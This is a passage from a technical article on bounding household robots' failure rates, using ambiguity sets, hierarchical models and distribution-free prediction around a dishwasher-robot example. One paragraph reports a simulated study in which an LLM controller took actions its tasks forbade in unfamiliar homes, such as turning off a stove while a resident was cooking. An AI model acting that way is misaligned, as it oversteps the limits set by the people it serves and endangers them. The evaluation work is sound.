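All four bounds rise with p until they reach 1, so the tester can apply the formula to an upper confidence limit on p. For 20 failures in 1,000 episodes, the exact one-sided 95% limit is about 2.9%, which is the value used in the last column of the table. (The earlier figure of 3.1% was the upper end of a two-sided interval.) We have 95% confidence that p is at most 2.9%, and if it is, the bound holds for every distribution in the set at once.

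The sampling error adds 0.9 percentage points to the total variation bound but 4.5 points to the density-ratio bound, because the density-ratio bound multiplies any error in p by five. This is a serious problem when failures are rare.

The earlier objection that the 50 episodes in one home are not independent draws from P matters less if the tester defines the centre as unloadings in these 20 homes, with equal weight on each. If one unloading in a home doesn't affect the next, the limit of 2.9% is valid even though some homes are much worse than others, because for a given average rate, differences between the homes make the total number of failures vary less than a binomial count. But this limit applies only to those 20 homes, so the ambiguity set now has to account for every difference between them and the homes of future customers.

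### What the distributions may change

Critics can object that the worst distribution in the set is unrealistic because it makes only the scenes where this robot fails more common. Real homes do not differ from test homes in that way. If a family owns more wine glasses, the robot will have more successes unloading them as well as more failures.

Defenders can answer by putting more knowledge into the set. Suppose the mix of homes may change, but what happens within each kind of home stays as it was in the test. At the observed rates, the four bounds then fall considerably:

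| Ambiguity set | Any scene may become more common | Only whole homes may become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, d = 0.05 | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Density ratio, k = 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Chi-squared, r = 0.1 | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| Kullback–Leibler, r = 0.1 | 10.9% | 4.5% |

Each home starts with a weight of 5%. In the total variation set, the worst distribution moves 5% of the total weight from homes without breakages to the home where the robot broke something in 20% of episodes. This raises the breakage rate by 5% × 20%, or one percentage point. In the density-ratio set, the worst distribution puts all the weight on the four worst homes, which had 18 breakages in 200 episodes.

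These figures rest on two unsafe assumptions, that the rates observed in 50 episodes per home are exact and that every future home resembles one of the 20. Still, what is allowed to vary can matter more than which divergence is used, and a bound is hard to interpret unless the report states both.

### Sets that allow the scenes themselves to change

Suppose a tester tries the hypothetical grasp only at friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.2. The grasp fails below 0.2, so p is zero. The density-ratio, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler bounds are also zero, whatever the radius. No distribution in these sets can give positive probability to a scene that the centre excludes, because the ratio to the centre's probability would be infinite.

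Some divergence sets do allow scenes that were not in the test. An unrestricted total variation set can move weight d to such scenes, although Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature rules this out. The swapped Kullback–Leibler set also allows them. Neither set distinguishes a scene much like those in the test from one that is very different.

Wasserstein sets do make that distinction. The tester chooses a measure of how much one scene differs from another, such as the difference in friction. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average change needed to turn one into the other, and the set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the centre. A small change to many scenes can add as much distance as a large change to a few.

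Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, work out the worst-case probability for such sets. A scene already in F costs nothing to turn into a failure. For any other scene, the cost is its distance to the nearest scene in F. With a limited budget, the way to create the most failures is to convert the nearest scenes first and continue outwards until the budget runs out. If it runs out at distance u, then

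robust bound = the centre's probability of a scene within distance u of F.

The budget fixes u. Add up the distances to F of all the scenes within u, weighted by their probability under the centre, and u is the distance at which the total equals the budget. (If many scenes lie at exactly that distance, the budget may cover only some of them, and the bound counts only that share.)

With friction uniform from 0.05 to 1.2, the grasp's failure rate was 13%. A budget that allows an average change in friction of 0.01 would hardly affect this rate if the change were spread evenly over all scenes. The worst distribution instead uses the whole budget to lower friction in scenes just above 0.2. This can turn every scene with friction up to about 0.35 into a failure, so the bound is the centre's probability of a friction below 0.35, or about 26%. With the centre that runs from 0.3 to 1.2, the same budget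 gives a bound of about 7.5%, whereas the three divergence sets gave zero.

A Wasserstein bound needs more information than the others. The tester has to know how far each test scene was from a failure, and the pass-or-fail results of the dishwasher test don't include this. A falsification search can help find that distance, for example by mapping the friction at which a grasp starts to fail. The tester also has to put different changes on one scale, and it is not obvious how many degrees of tilt should count as much as a drop of 0.1 in friction.

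The problem of excluded scenes gets worse the more finely the tester describes a scene. If the description includes the address, every new customer's home lies outside the centre, and a density-ratio set covers only the 20 test homes. If the description includes only the type of dish, how wet it is, its position and the lighting, new homes may contain the same scenes in different proportions. But the tester must then assume that the robot's chance of failing depends only on those four things, which would be false if a loose rack or a slippery floor also affected it.

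### What roboticists have done with the idea

Roboticists have used ambiguity sets both to train policies and to certify them, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In training, roboticists look for a policy with a low worst-case failure rate. In certification, they calculate the worst-case failure rate of an existing policy, whether or not it was trained robustly. A robustly trained policy may still have no valid bound.

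Majumdar, Farid and Sonar do both in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2020). They first presented the method in 2018 for robots whose future environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, and added the robust version in the 2020 paper. The method learns a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws its policy from it. The guarantee applies to the average failure rate across those draws.

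Their robust bound has the same two steps as the last column of the dishwasher table. The first step puts an upper limit on the failure rate under the training distribution, using the results in the training environments and a penalty for how far the learned distribution over policies is from one fixed in advance. The penalty is necessary because the same environments are used to choose the policies and to evaluate them. The second step finds the largest failure rate whose two-outcome Kullback–Leibler divergence from that limit is within the stated radius.

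The researchers tested the robust version on a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid cylindrical obstacles. The training environments favoured thin cylinders, while the test environments used all thicknesses equally. Because they had designed both distributions, the researchers could calculate the divergence between them, about 0.082, and use it as the radius. With 5,000 training environments and 99% confidence, the bound on the failure rate was 19.7%. The actual failure rate in the test environments was about 8.2%.

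The bound was more than twice the actual failure rate, only partly because of looseness in the mathematics. The test distribution was also much easier than the worst one in the set. The ordinary policy failed about 5.4% of the time in the training environments, and for a policy with that rate, some distribution within a radius of 0.082 would produce a failure rate of about 17%. A bound that covers every distribution in the set has to be at least that high.

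Majumdar, Farid and Sonar also trained a simulated arm to grasp household-sized objects. They guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%, and the arm succeeded with 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The guarantee applies only to new objects from the same distribution as the 2,000 used in training, so it is not robust to a change in that distribution.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) describes how to certify a given policy. The tester runs the policy many times in a simulator or on a physical robot, calculates the exact one-sided upper limit on its failure rate, and adds a stated amount α to allow for a difference between the test and real use. In the dishwasher test, with α = 0.05, this gives 2.9% + 5% = 7.9%, the same as the total variation bound.

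Vincent, Feldman and Schwager make a weaker assumption than a total variation limit, because theirs restricts the results and not the scenes. For a yes-or-no outcome, it means that the real failure rate is at most α higher than the rate in the test. The bound is therefore valid in more situations, but the tester has to assume something very close to the conclusion. Evidence about kitchens could support a claim that wet glasses are at most five times as common as in the test. It is harder to see what evidence, other than failures in real use, could directly support a claim that the failure rate rises by at most five points. They concede that specifying α "may be challenging".

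A simulation tested the method on a four-legged robot, varying how much its starting position differed between runs. The tests used allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. The bound held at least as often as promised whenever the true increase in the failure rate was within the allowance. This confirms that the calculation works, but it doesn't show which allowance a real robot needs.

They also warn that if a maker tests ten policies and advertises the one with the lowest bound, that bound is more likely than the others to be too low by luck. To keep 95% confidence in the advertised figure, each of the ten bounds needs a confidence level of about 99.5%. A report on a single policy should therefore say how many others the maker tested.

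Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, use ambiguity sets for training. To measure distance between complicated scenes, their method, DRAGEN, uses a neural network to compress each object into a short list of numbers. A second network learns to predict from these numbers how badly the policy will do. The training encourages objects with similar numbers to have similar predicted results. DRAGEN then changes the numbers to make the predicted result worse, turns them back into objects, such as mugs with smaller openings, and trains the policy on those too.

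On a real arm with 40 common objects, three policies trained with DRAGEN grasped 95% to 97.5% of the objects. Three policies trained without added objects grasped 82.5% to 85%, and three trained with randomly assembled shapes grasped 90% each. These are good results for the training method, but they are ordinary success rates on one set of objects. DRAGEN's theory includes a worst-case bound, but the bound applies to the *predicted* result, which may differ from what the robot does. The training procedure also replaces the fixed radius with a penalty for moving further from the original objects, so it gives no guarantee over any particular set of distributions.

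Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, built the bounds for simulation runs into a controller for underwater robots. The robot uses the bounds while moving to stay clear of an object whose position it knows only roughly. In simulation, the controller ran about a thousand times a second. Han and colleagues contrast this use of the bounds with their original purpose, which was to verify an existing controller.

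### Why current benchmarks stop short of a bound

A brief search for evaluations of manipulation policies from 2025 and 2026 found none that reports a robust bound over a stated set of distributions, though it may have missed some. Recent benchmarks instead tend to give a separate success rate for each changed condition.

*RoboCasa-Shift*, for example, tests one policy on household tasks under four kinds of change, each at several levels of severity. The policy succeeds 73.8% of the time in unchanged conditions. Increasing levels of camera blur reduce this to 55.0%, 22.5% and 0%. Moving the robot's starting position lowers the success rate by 7.5 to 26.3 percentage points. Changes in lighting have little effect on average, but the success rate rises on some tasks and falls on others.

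Such a list is close to a robust bound, but it doesn't say how common each condition may be. If any mix of the conditions is possible, the bound is the worst entry on the list, so the failure rate could be 100% in a home where the camera is always badly blurred. If the middle level of blur affects at most a tenth of attempts, and the rest happen in unchanged conditions, the failure rate is at most 0.9 × 26.2% + 0.1 × 77.5%, or about 31%. The benchmark's developers could not have estimated that one-tenth limit from their own data, but a robot manufacturer might be able to if its repair logs included a thousand dirty cameras.

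*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a broader test, with 17 policies, 22 changes that are fixed from the start and 20 that arise while the robot is working. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeds in 97.1% of ordinary episodes but averages only 64.6% over the 20 changes that arise during operation. This average weights every change equally. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate ranges from 42.8% in the hardest of the six categories of change to 95.4% in the easiest.

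The published figures are enough for a simple density-ratio bound. Suppose no category is more than twice as common in use as in the benchmark, and the mix within each category stays the same. The worst distribution then doubles the weight of the two hardest categories and gives the remaining weight to the third hardest. Average success falls from 64.6% to about 49.3%, so the robust bound on the failure rate is about 50.7%. This bound leaves out sampling error and covers only episodes in which one of the 20 changes occurs. But calculating it took only a few lines of arithmetic and no new robot trials, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the lack of such bounds.

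### A robust statement about the dishwasher robot

A tester who chose the density-ratio set could write:

> We tested only this version of the policy, in 20 homes with 50 unloadings in each, and the robot broke something in 20 of the 1,000 unloadings. We describe each unloading by the dishes involved, how wet they were, where they stood and how bright the kitchen was. If no combination of these features is more than five times as common in use as in our test, we are 95% confident that the robot will break something in at most 14.5% of unloadings. The annex gives our evidence for the factor of five. We assume that the robot's chance of breaking something depends only on these features. The bound does not cover situations that never arose in the test, such as a child reaching into the rack.

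The bound of 14.5% is much higher than the observed 2%, and a maker may be reluctant to print it. Defenders would say that most of the difference comes from real ignorance about homes, which the 2% does not reflect. A critic could fairly reply that the difference also comes from the choice of five as the factor, and that the tester needs good evidence for both that factor and the centre.

Readers who disagree with the factor can at least replace it. Someone who thinks wet glasses might be ten times as common as in the test can double the bound to 29%. Readers can also start from the failure rate they would accept and work out the factor. If a restaurant owner would accept breakages in 10% of unloadings, the robot is good enough as long as the situations in which it fails are at most about three and a half times as common as in the test. The owner may be able to judge that by looking into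 the restaurant's dishwasher for a week.

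## The case for giving each home its own failure rate

A household robot usually works in one home, with the same dishwasher, glasses and lighting every day, so a robot that breaks a glass this week is more likely than most to break another next week. Supporters of per-home rates argue that a pooled rate therefore fits almost no home. In the dishwasher test, the pooled breakage rate was 2%, but 14 of the 20 homes had no breakages, one had a rate of 20%, and only three had an observed rate of 2%.

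Statisticians have long used hierarchical models for related measurements, such as repeated readings from one patient or the scores of pupils in one class. A hierarchical model of homes estimates the average failure rate and how much the rate varies from home to home.

A maker with 100,000 robots in use still needs the average failure rate to forecast warranty claims, and can largely ignore which owners file them. But even the maker will get the wrong margin of error if it treats 1,000 episodes in 20 homes as 1,000 independent observations.

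### A distribution of rates

The simplest such model for yes-or-no results is the beta-binomial, which has two levels:

rate in a home ~ Beta(a, b)

failures in that home ~ Binomial(J, rate)

In the first line, the home's true failure rate comes from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. The distribution's mean is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more closely the rates cluster around that mean. In the second line, the robot runs J episodes in the home, and each fails with probability equal to that home's rate.

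The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes in the same home. It equals the variance of the homes' true failure rates divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean rate. It is 0 if all homes have the same rate, and 1 if the robot always fails in some homes and never in the rest. In the beta-binomial model, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

The tester can fit the model to the dishwasher test by comparing the variance of the 20 observed rates with the variance expected by chance. The observed variance is 0.00236, a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. If every home had a true rate of 2%, the variance would be 0.02 × 0.98 / 50 = 0.00039, a standard deviation of 2 points. The observed variance is 6.0 times as large. In the model, this ratio equals 1 + (J − 1)ρ, so with J = 50, ρ is about 0.10 and a + b is about 8.8. A mean of 2% then gives roughly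 Beta(0.175, 8.6).

Even an intraclass correlation of 0.10 matters a great deal when failures are rare. In the fitted model, an unloading in a randomly chosen home has a 2% chance of causing a breakage, but the chance is 12% if another unloading in that home has already caused one.

The fitted curve is very lopsided. Half of all homes have a failure rate below about 0.15%, and about one in eight has a rate above 5%. Only about 13% have a rate between 1% and 3%, so 2% is a poor estimate for most homes.

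The model can be compared with a single rate of 2% by calculating how many of the 20 homes each would lead a tester to expect at each number of breakages:

| Breakages in 50 unloadings | One rate for all homes | Beta-binomial | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 14.2 | 14 |
| 1 or 2 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1 |

A single rate for all the homes fits the data badly. If every home had the same rate, the chance that any of the 20 would have ten or more breakages would be about one in a million. The beta-binomial fits well, though partly because its two parameters were set to match the mean and variance of the same data.

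### How much 1,000 episodes are worth

The ratio of 6.0 is called the design effect. It is the factor by which the variance of an average grows because the episodes come in groups. With equal groups,

design effect = 1 + (J − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which here is about 170. The tester's 1,000 episodes give as precise an estimate of the average rate across homes as 170 episodes in 170 different homes would. The standard error of the 2% estimate is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.44 if the episodes were independent.

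The smaller figure is reasonable for the average over these 20 homes, but anyone applying the result to other homes needs the larger one.

A standard 95% interval based on the 20 home rates runs from about −0.3% to 4.3%, but a failure rate can't be negative. One way to avoid this is to draw 20 homes at random from the 20 tested, allowing repeats and keeping each home's episodes together, then recalculate the average and repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of these averages run from 0.3% to 4.4%, compared with 1.2% to 3.1% for the naive interval.

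*Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which evaluates models that predict what happens next in a video, takes this approach. Its 27,000 trials came from only 704 videos, so it redraws whole videos 10,000 times. The dishwasher test has far fewer groups. With 20 homes, about 36% of the redraws leave out the worst home, so the interval depends heavily on whether one household is in the sample. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that error estimates that allow for grouping can be unreliable when there are few groups.

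Grouping trials by home also increases the number needed to compare policies. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, it takes about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. With a design effect of 6 and different homes for each policy, it would take more than 2,000 trials per policy.

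### More homes or more episodes

The tester could return to the same 20 homes and run more episodes, but this would hardly improve the estimate. To see why, let p be the true rate in a randomly chosen home, and let σ² be the variance of p across homes, which is the between-home variance. In a home with rate p, the observed rate over J episodes has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/J. The total variance is the variance of those averages plus the average of those variances:

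variance of one home's observed rate = σ² + W/J,

where W is the average of p(1 − p) across homes. Averaging over K homes, chosen independently, divides this by K:

variance of the overall average = (σ² + W/J) / K.

More episodes per home reduce only the second term, so the variance approaches σ²/K as J grows. In the dishwasher test, σ is about 4.5 percentage points, so the standard error for 20 homes cannot fall below 1.0 point, no matter how many episodes each home has. Those 20 homes can never give a more precise estimate than about 195 independent episodes would.

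| Homes | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.09 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 1.01 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.61 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.53 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 points |

The last row, with one episode per home, gives the most precise average but doesn't show how much homes differ. It would also be expensive, because every episode requires a visit to a new home. If a visit costs c times as much as one more episode, the variance for a given budget is lowest at J = √(cW/σ²) episodes per home. In the fitted model, W/σ² equals a + b, or about 8.8, so J is about 30 when a visit costs as much as 100 episodes.

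Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, with furniture layouts in place of homes. Their benchmark uses IKEA's KALLAX shelf. A program leaves half of the shelf's 12 compartments empty, fills the rest with randomly chosen doors, drawers and other inserts, and prints instructions so that any laboratory can build the same shelf. They tested two robots, Boston Dynamics' Spot and Hello Robot's Stretch 3, in laboratories in two countries. The robots had to open a door or drawer by at least 10 cm. The 568 trials were spread over six to eight layouts for each robot and task.

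Results varied widely with the choice of layouts:

| Robot and task | Same layouts for both robots | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Subset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, drawers | 92.7% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Stretch, drawers | 58.1% | 61.9% | 51.3% | 70.7% |
| Spot, doors | 86.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Stretch, doors | 12.8% | 16.8% | 20.2% | 30.0% |

Spot was clearly better than Stretch at opening drawers when both robots faced the same layouts. But someone who tested Spot on the first subset and Stretch on the third would have found success rates of 65.0% for Spot and 70.7% for Stretch, and wrongly ranked Stretch higher.

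Across all layouts, Spot led Stretch by 24.4 percentage points on drawers, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 44.6 points. The interval is wide despite 376 drawer trials because there were only 14 layout results to average, six for Spot and eight for Stretch. The detectable differences that Gläßer and colleagues report imply standard errors of about 9 points for drawers and 13 for doors. Treating all trials as independent would make both standard errors about half as large.

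When comparing two robots, a tester can reduce this uncertainty by giving both the same scenes, because a hard scene then raises both failure rates. Gläßer and colleagues calculate that sharing half the layouts would reduce the smallest detectable difference on drawers from 23.2 to 18.3 points. Their formula assumes that a hard layout is equally hard for both robots, which may not be true if they have different arms. Sharing scenes also does not help a buyer estimate one robot's failure rate in a new home.

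### Estimates for the tested homes

The hierarchical model also changes what the tester should say about each home. A home with no breakages in 50 unloadings probably doesn't have a true rate of zero, and the home with ten was probably somewhat unlucky as well as difficult. The model therefore moves every observed rate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

estimate = w × (home's observed rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate), where w = J / (J + a + b).

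With 50 episodes, w is 0.85, so the home's own results count for most of the estimate. With five episodes it would be 0.36.

| Breakages in 50 unloadings | Observed rate | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 17.3% |

Shrinkage can also narrow the range of likely rates for a home. Taken alone, 50 unloadings without a breakage give a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the home's failure rate. If the fitted model is right, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 1.6%, because very low rates appear to be common among the other homes. The narrower range depends on the shape of the Beta curve near zero, which the tester assumed rather than observed.

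The model also assumes that a home's failure rate stays the same and that one episode does not affect the next. In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, the robot works through a series of jobs without anyone resetting the scene, so a mistake in one job can make later ones harder. Similarly, a glass left at an angle in a dishwasher could get in the way of the next plate. A tester who resets the rack each time avoids this problem but learns less about ordinary use.

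### How much homes differ in practice

The argument so far depends on the between-home variance, and the figure used for the dishwasher robot is invented. There is little evidence about real robots in real homes.

In simulation, ElMallah and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, the better of the two open-weight models in their study, in ten homes as well as the original house they had designed by hand. The model decided how to respond to events such as a smoke alarm or a request for medicine, while the simulator handled the details of movement. Of 191 combinations of a home and a task that suited it, they used the 174 that a scripted controller could complete, so every task was feasible. Gemma succeeded in 73 of them, or 42.0%. It would have scored 60.3% in the original house with the same mix of tasks. Moving from that house to the ten homes turned 40 successes into failures and 8 failures into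 successes.

Some of the failures followed a pattern. Gemma never took an action the task forbade in the original house, but it did in 15 episodes in the new homes. It turned off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes that included the relevant test.

Luck probably explains little of the gap. The 60.3% comes from only one run of each of the 20 tasks in the original house, but 19 of the 20 had the same outcome in a second run there. A report based on that house alone would have been too optimistic about the other ten houses.

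However, the results from the ten new homes are little evidence that success rates differ between homes. Gemma's success rate ranged from 4 out of 17 to 8 out of 15, but that is less variation than chance alone would produce on average if all ten homes shared one rate. The chi-squared statistic is about 5.7, and its expected value under a shared rate is about 9. The test is not very sensitive, because there were fewer than 20 episodes per home and the tasks varied in difficulty.

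The most detailed results by home for physical robots come from *On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023), which tested a system called Dobb-E in ten homes in and around New York. In each home, people demonstrated each task about 24 times with a hand-held gripper, and the researchers trained the policy on those demonstrations. The robot then tried each of 109 tasks ten times and succeeded in 81% of the attempts. Adding up the results by home gives success rates from 65% (71 of 110) to 93% (84 of 90).

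If homes are the sampling units, the standard error of Dobb-E's average success rate is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if all 1,090 attempts were independent. This is again a design effect of about 6. But the tasks differed between homes, and some were much harder than others. In the home with the lowest score, the robot failed all 20 attempts to operate a kettle switch and an air fryer. Without those two tasks, that home's success rate would have been 79%. If success depended only on the task and not on the home, differences this large between homes would still arise about 6% of the time. A tester would have to repeat the same tasks in every home to separate the effect of the home from that of the task.

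More recent work provides less evidence of this kind:

- *π0.5* (2025) tested a policy in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. Its scores are the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed, so they are not failure rates.
- *SimVLA* (2026) reports 2,120 real trials, but only one of its three test sites was a real home. One home gives no information about the variance between homes.
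- *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) gives separate results for four test environments, with 15 trials in each. In one set of pouring trials, success was 13%, 27%, 67% and 67%.

The paper on human videos reports a pooled success rate of 43.3% for that set, with an interval of 30.6% to 56.8%. If we treated the four environments as a random sample and used them to predict the average over similar environments, the interval would run from about 0% to 87%. This is the most extreme of the paper's 18 sets of results. In 16 of them, chance could easily explain the differences among the four environments.

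Companies may have better data. In July 2026, the website humanoid.guide reported that the company Sunday had tested its robot Memo on folding laundry in homes it had never seen. Sunday gave a success rate of 99.1%, plus or minus 0.3 points, with 778 successful folds. The 0.3 is about one standard error if every fold is independent. A reader would need the number of homes and the results in each to calculate a margin of error that applies to new homes.

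Better training may also reduce the differences between homes. The *π0.5* researchers trained versions of their policy on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes. This suggests that an unfamiliar home need not lower average performance much, although results in a few homes could still be very poor. The between-home variance depends on the policy, so a tester has to estimate it again after each major update.

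### Predicting a new home without a Beta distribution

Someone who distrusts the Beta distribution can still make a prediction for a new home. The main assumption is that the new home is exchangeable with the tested ones, meaning that their order is irrelevant and any of them could equally well have been the new one. This holds if the tester drew all 21 homes at random from the same population, but not if the first 20 belonged to volunteers with tidy kitchens.

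Suppose the robot also does 50 unloadings in the new home. Under exchangeability, the new home is equally likely to hold any position when the 21 homes are ranked by number of breakages. The chance that it has more breakages than all 20 tested homes is therefore at most 1 in 21. The highest number in the test was 10, so the probability that the new home will have no more than 10 breakages is at least 95.2%. The second-highest was 5, and the probability of no more than 5 breakages is at least 90.5%.

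The beta-binomial model makes a more precise prediction, with about a 96% chance of no more than 6 breakages. The distribution-free method gives a higher limit of 10 because it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. It also needs at least 19 homes for a 95% upper limit and 99 homes for a 99% limit. With fewer, it cannot rule out any number of breakages.

Testers often want to predict the outcome of a single episode in a new home. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, developed several methods for this. In the simplest, the tester picks one episode at random from each home and discards the rest, so that the remaining episodes are independent. This is valid, but it leaves data unused, and the result depends on which episodes the tester picked. A better version repeats the selection many times and combines the results.

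The method in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses all the episodes at once. Suppose the tester records the robot's peak grip force in each unloading and wants a limit that the force will stay within, with 95% probability, during the next unloading in a new home. The method gives each of the 20 tested homes a total weight of 1/21, divided equally among that home's episodes. It gives the remaining 1/21 to the new home and treats that home's force as infinite to be safe. The limit is the lowest force for which the episodes at or below it have at least 95% of the total weight.

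Each of the 1,000 episodes has a weight of 1/1,050, so the tester must count up to the 998th-lowest force, which is the third highest. If all the episodes were independent, the 951st-lowest would be enough. The tester has to count further because a new home may be unlike any of the 20.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a target of 80% coverage, meaning that 80% of new observations should fall within the predicted range. With 20 groups of two observations, half of them used to fit the model, their method covered 85.5%. A method from Dunn and colleagues that averages the groups without reserving weight for the new one covered only 76.6%. With 100 groups of five, Lee's method covered 81.3% and Dunn's covered 79.5%, so the reserved weight matters most when there are few groups.

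All these guarantees are averages over homes. A limit with 95% coverage could hold for every unloading in 19 homes out of 20 and for none in the twentieth. The prediction "this unloading will break nothing" was right 98% of the time in the dishwasher test, but only 80% of the time in the worst home. "95% coverage in a new home" is therefore not a guarantee about any particular buyer's kitchen, though a buyer may easily read it as one.

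Lee and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for repeated measurements under the same known conditions. It does more to limit high error rates in particular groups, but it gives a wider range when the underlying model is poor. They also cite proofs that, when conditions vary continuously, no distribution-free method can guarantee coverage in every condition with a range of finite width. To guarantee a result for one home, the tester needs either further assumptions or data from that home.

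### Clusters, tails and the worst home

Breakage rates may not follow a smooth curve across homes. Perhaps most homes are easy for the robot and a few are hard because they have one particular feature, such as thin wine glasses. If 90% of homes have a breakage rate of 0.56% and 10% have a rate of 15%, the average is again 2% and the expected number of homes without breakages in the dishwasher test is 13.6. The test data are about twice as likely under this two-cluster model as under the Beta curve, but the model has three adjustable numbers and the Beta has two, so 20 homes are too few to show which is better.

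The two models match on the average failure rate but differ on the rates of individual homes. In the Beta model, the median rate is about 0.15%, and about 1.4% of homes have rates above 20%. In the two-cluster model, the median is 0.56%, and no home has a rate above 15%. Claims about the average are therefore safer than claims about the typical home or the worst homes.

Researchers can allow for clusters. *RoboArena* (2025), a system for comparing policies across real-world tests, assumes that each trial belongs to one of several unobserved difficulty categories. Each policy has an overall ability and an adjustment for each category, so one policy may do relatively well in hard trials and another in easy ones. Researchers must still choose the number of categories, and a rare category may have almost no data.

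It is better to find out why the robot fails more often in some homes. In the follow-up to the dishwasher test, eight of the ten breakages in the worst home involved wet wine glasses in the upper rack. A tester can record whether each home has such glasses and add this to the model as a known feature. If this explains most of the difference between homes, the remaining between-home variance will be smaller, and buyers can tell which group their home belongs to.

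The tail of the distribution is harder to estimate. If one home in 50 has a feature that makes the robot dangerous, a random sample of 20 homes will miss all such homes about two times out of three. The Beta curve still gives a percentage of homes with failure rates above 20%, but that figure comes mainly from the curve's assumed shape. Running more episodes in the same homes would not help. It is possible to bound the share of high-failure homes without assuming a shape, but this requires sampling many homes.

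Even within the range the test covers, the fit is uncertain. Maximum likelihood, another standard way of fitting the model, gives almost the same curve, Beta(0.18, 8.9), but the standard errors for the two parameters are about 0.1 and 7. Leaving out the worst home lowers the average failure rate from 2% to 1.1%, the design effect from 6.0 to 2.9, and the estimated share of homes with a rate above 5% from one in eight to one in twenty.

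Defenders can reply that this instability is real, and the evidence about bad homes does come mostly from one household. The pooled figure of 2% depends on that household just as much, though readers can't see that from the figure alone. This is a reason to report the uncertainty, but it doesn't justify printing "one home in eight" as if the tester had counted those homes.

### A statement with per-home rates

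The tester could write:

> We tested this version of the policy in 20 homes, with 50 unloadings in each. The robot broke something in 20 of the 1,000 unloadings, and half of those were in one home. For homes chosen in the same way, we estimate an average breakage rate of 2%, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.3% to 4.4%. We estimate that about one in eight of these homes has a rate above 5%, but without our worst home this estimate would be one in twenty. If the robot does 50 unloadings in another home chosen in the same way, there is at least a 90% chance that it will break something in no more than five of them. This chance is an average over homes and does not apply to each one. The annex describes how we chose the homes and lists the results for each.

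The list of results by home matters most. It takes up only 20 lines, and with it a reader can recalculate the design effect, try a model with clusters, or see how the results change without the worst home. A reader can't do any of this with only the total, "20 breakages in 1,000 unloadings".

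## Whether any of the three reports avoids choosing a distribution

All three kinds of report assume something about the base distribution, which nobody has, but some of these assumptions are much stronger than others. The robust bound of 14.5% for the dishwasher robot starts from the mix of scenes in one test. The hierarchical model's average of 2% treats 20 homes as a fair sample of all homes. The list of failures found by falsification depends on somebody's view of which scenes could happen.

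### One scale for all three

Each report gives the highest failure rate over some ambiguity set, and the sets differ only in how much they allow.

At one end, the set contains every distribution over the possible scenes. If the scene fully determines whether the robot fails, one failing scene raises the bound to 100%, because the set includes a distribution containing only that scene. Falsification likewise shows that the robot can fail but puts no limit on how often. If the policy is partly random, the bound is the highest failure probability in any one scene. The robot broke 12 of 30 wet wine glasses, so the estimated failure probability for that scene is 40%.

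At the other end, the set contains a single distribution, and the bound is the ordinary average, as *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) points out. A tester who assumes that the 20 homes represent one population gets the hierarchical model's average of 2%.

The set of all mixtures of the tested homes lies between the two ends. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) uses such a set to train models on data from several sources whose proportions in use are unknown. If home i has failure rate r_i and weight w_i, the mixture's failure rate is the sum of w_i r_i. This sum is largest when the worst tested home has all the weight, so the bound is that home's failure rate, which was 10 breakages in 50 unloadings, or 20%.

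Limiting how much any home may count fills in the steps:

| Distributions allowed | Highest breakage rate |
|---|---|
| Equal weight on all 20 homes | 2% |
| No home counts more than twice as much as in the test | 4% |
| No home counts more than five times as much | 9% |
| No home counts more than ten times as much | 15% |
| Any mixture of the 20 homes | 20% |
| Any distribution over scenes | At least 40%, and 100% if some scene always causes a breakage |

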